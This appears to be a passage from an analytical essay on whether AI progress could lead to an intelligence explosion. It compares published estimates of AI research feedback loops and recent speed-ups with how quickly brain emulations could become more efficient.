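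Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires AI both to do a larger share of research tasks and to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. If only the cost falls, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion 49% of the time, and in 80% of them falling costs are the weaker of the two factors.

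An accurate emulation of a good engineer would meet much of the first requirement on the day it started, because it could do any of the engineer's work that didn't need a laboratory. The difficulty would be the cost, so the efficiency estimate of 1.07 is the most relevant number in the table. It is almost exactly at the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, but it is an estimate for AI software and could be well off for brain models.

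Cunningham and colleagues test for acceleration without assuming that AI does all the research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on how much engineers say AI has helped them since coding agents appeared, and they think the gain has been rising. No one can do the same calculation for emulations, because emulations have so far contributed nothing to research.

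### Faster AI progress and the emulation case

AI progress seems to have sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to Chan and colleagues, that length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. They also report that about every 4.5 months, better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

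Neither result measures the recalcitrance of AI, because the effort changed as well. If progress becomes twice as fast, each unit of progress has become harder if the effort tripled, but easier if the effort rose by only half. The gains in training efficiency show that AI software had a lot of room to improve, but AI developers can keep any change that makes a model better at its tasks, while someone improving an emulation has to reject changes that would turn it into a different person. The length of the tasks AI can do also can't be converted into the number of chips that an emulated brain needs.

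Fast AI progress matters more for the other half of the fraction. If AI systems become good researchers before anyone emulates a human, they can do the research on emulation too. The emulations' optimisation power then comes mostly from outside, and crossover may never happen. Suppose the AI research effort grows exponentially at a rate *g*. Solving the rate relation with that effort in place of *I* gives, after a while,

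$$I \propto e^{gt/(1+a)}$$

Even at *a* = 1, where emulated researchers working alone would produce only linear growth, the efficiency of emulations now grows exponentially. If the AI effort doubled every year, emulations would double in efficiency every two years until the available improvements ran out.
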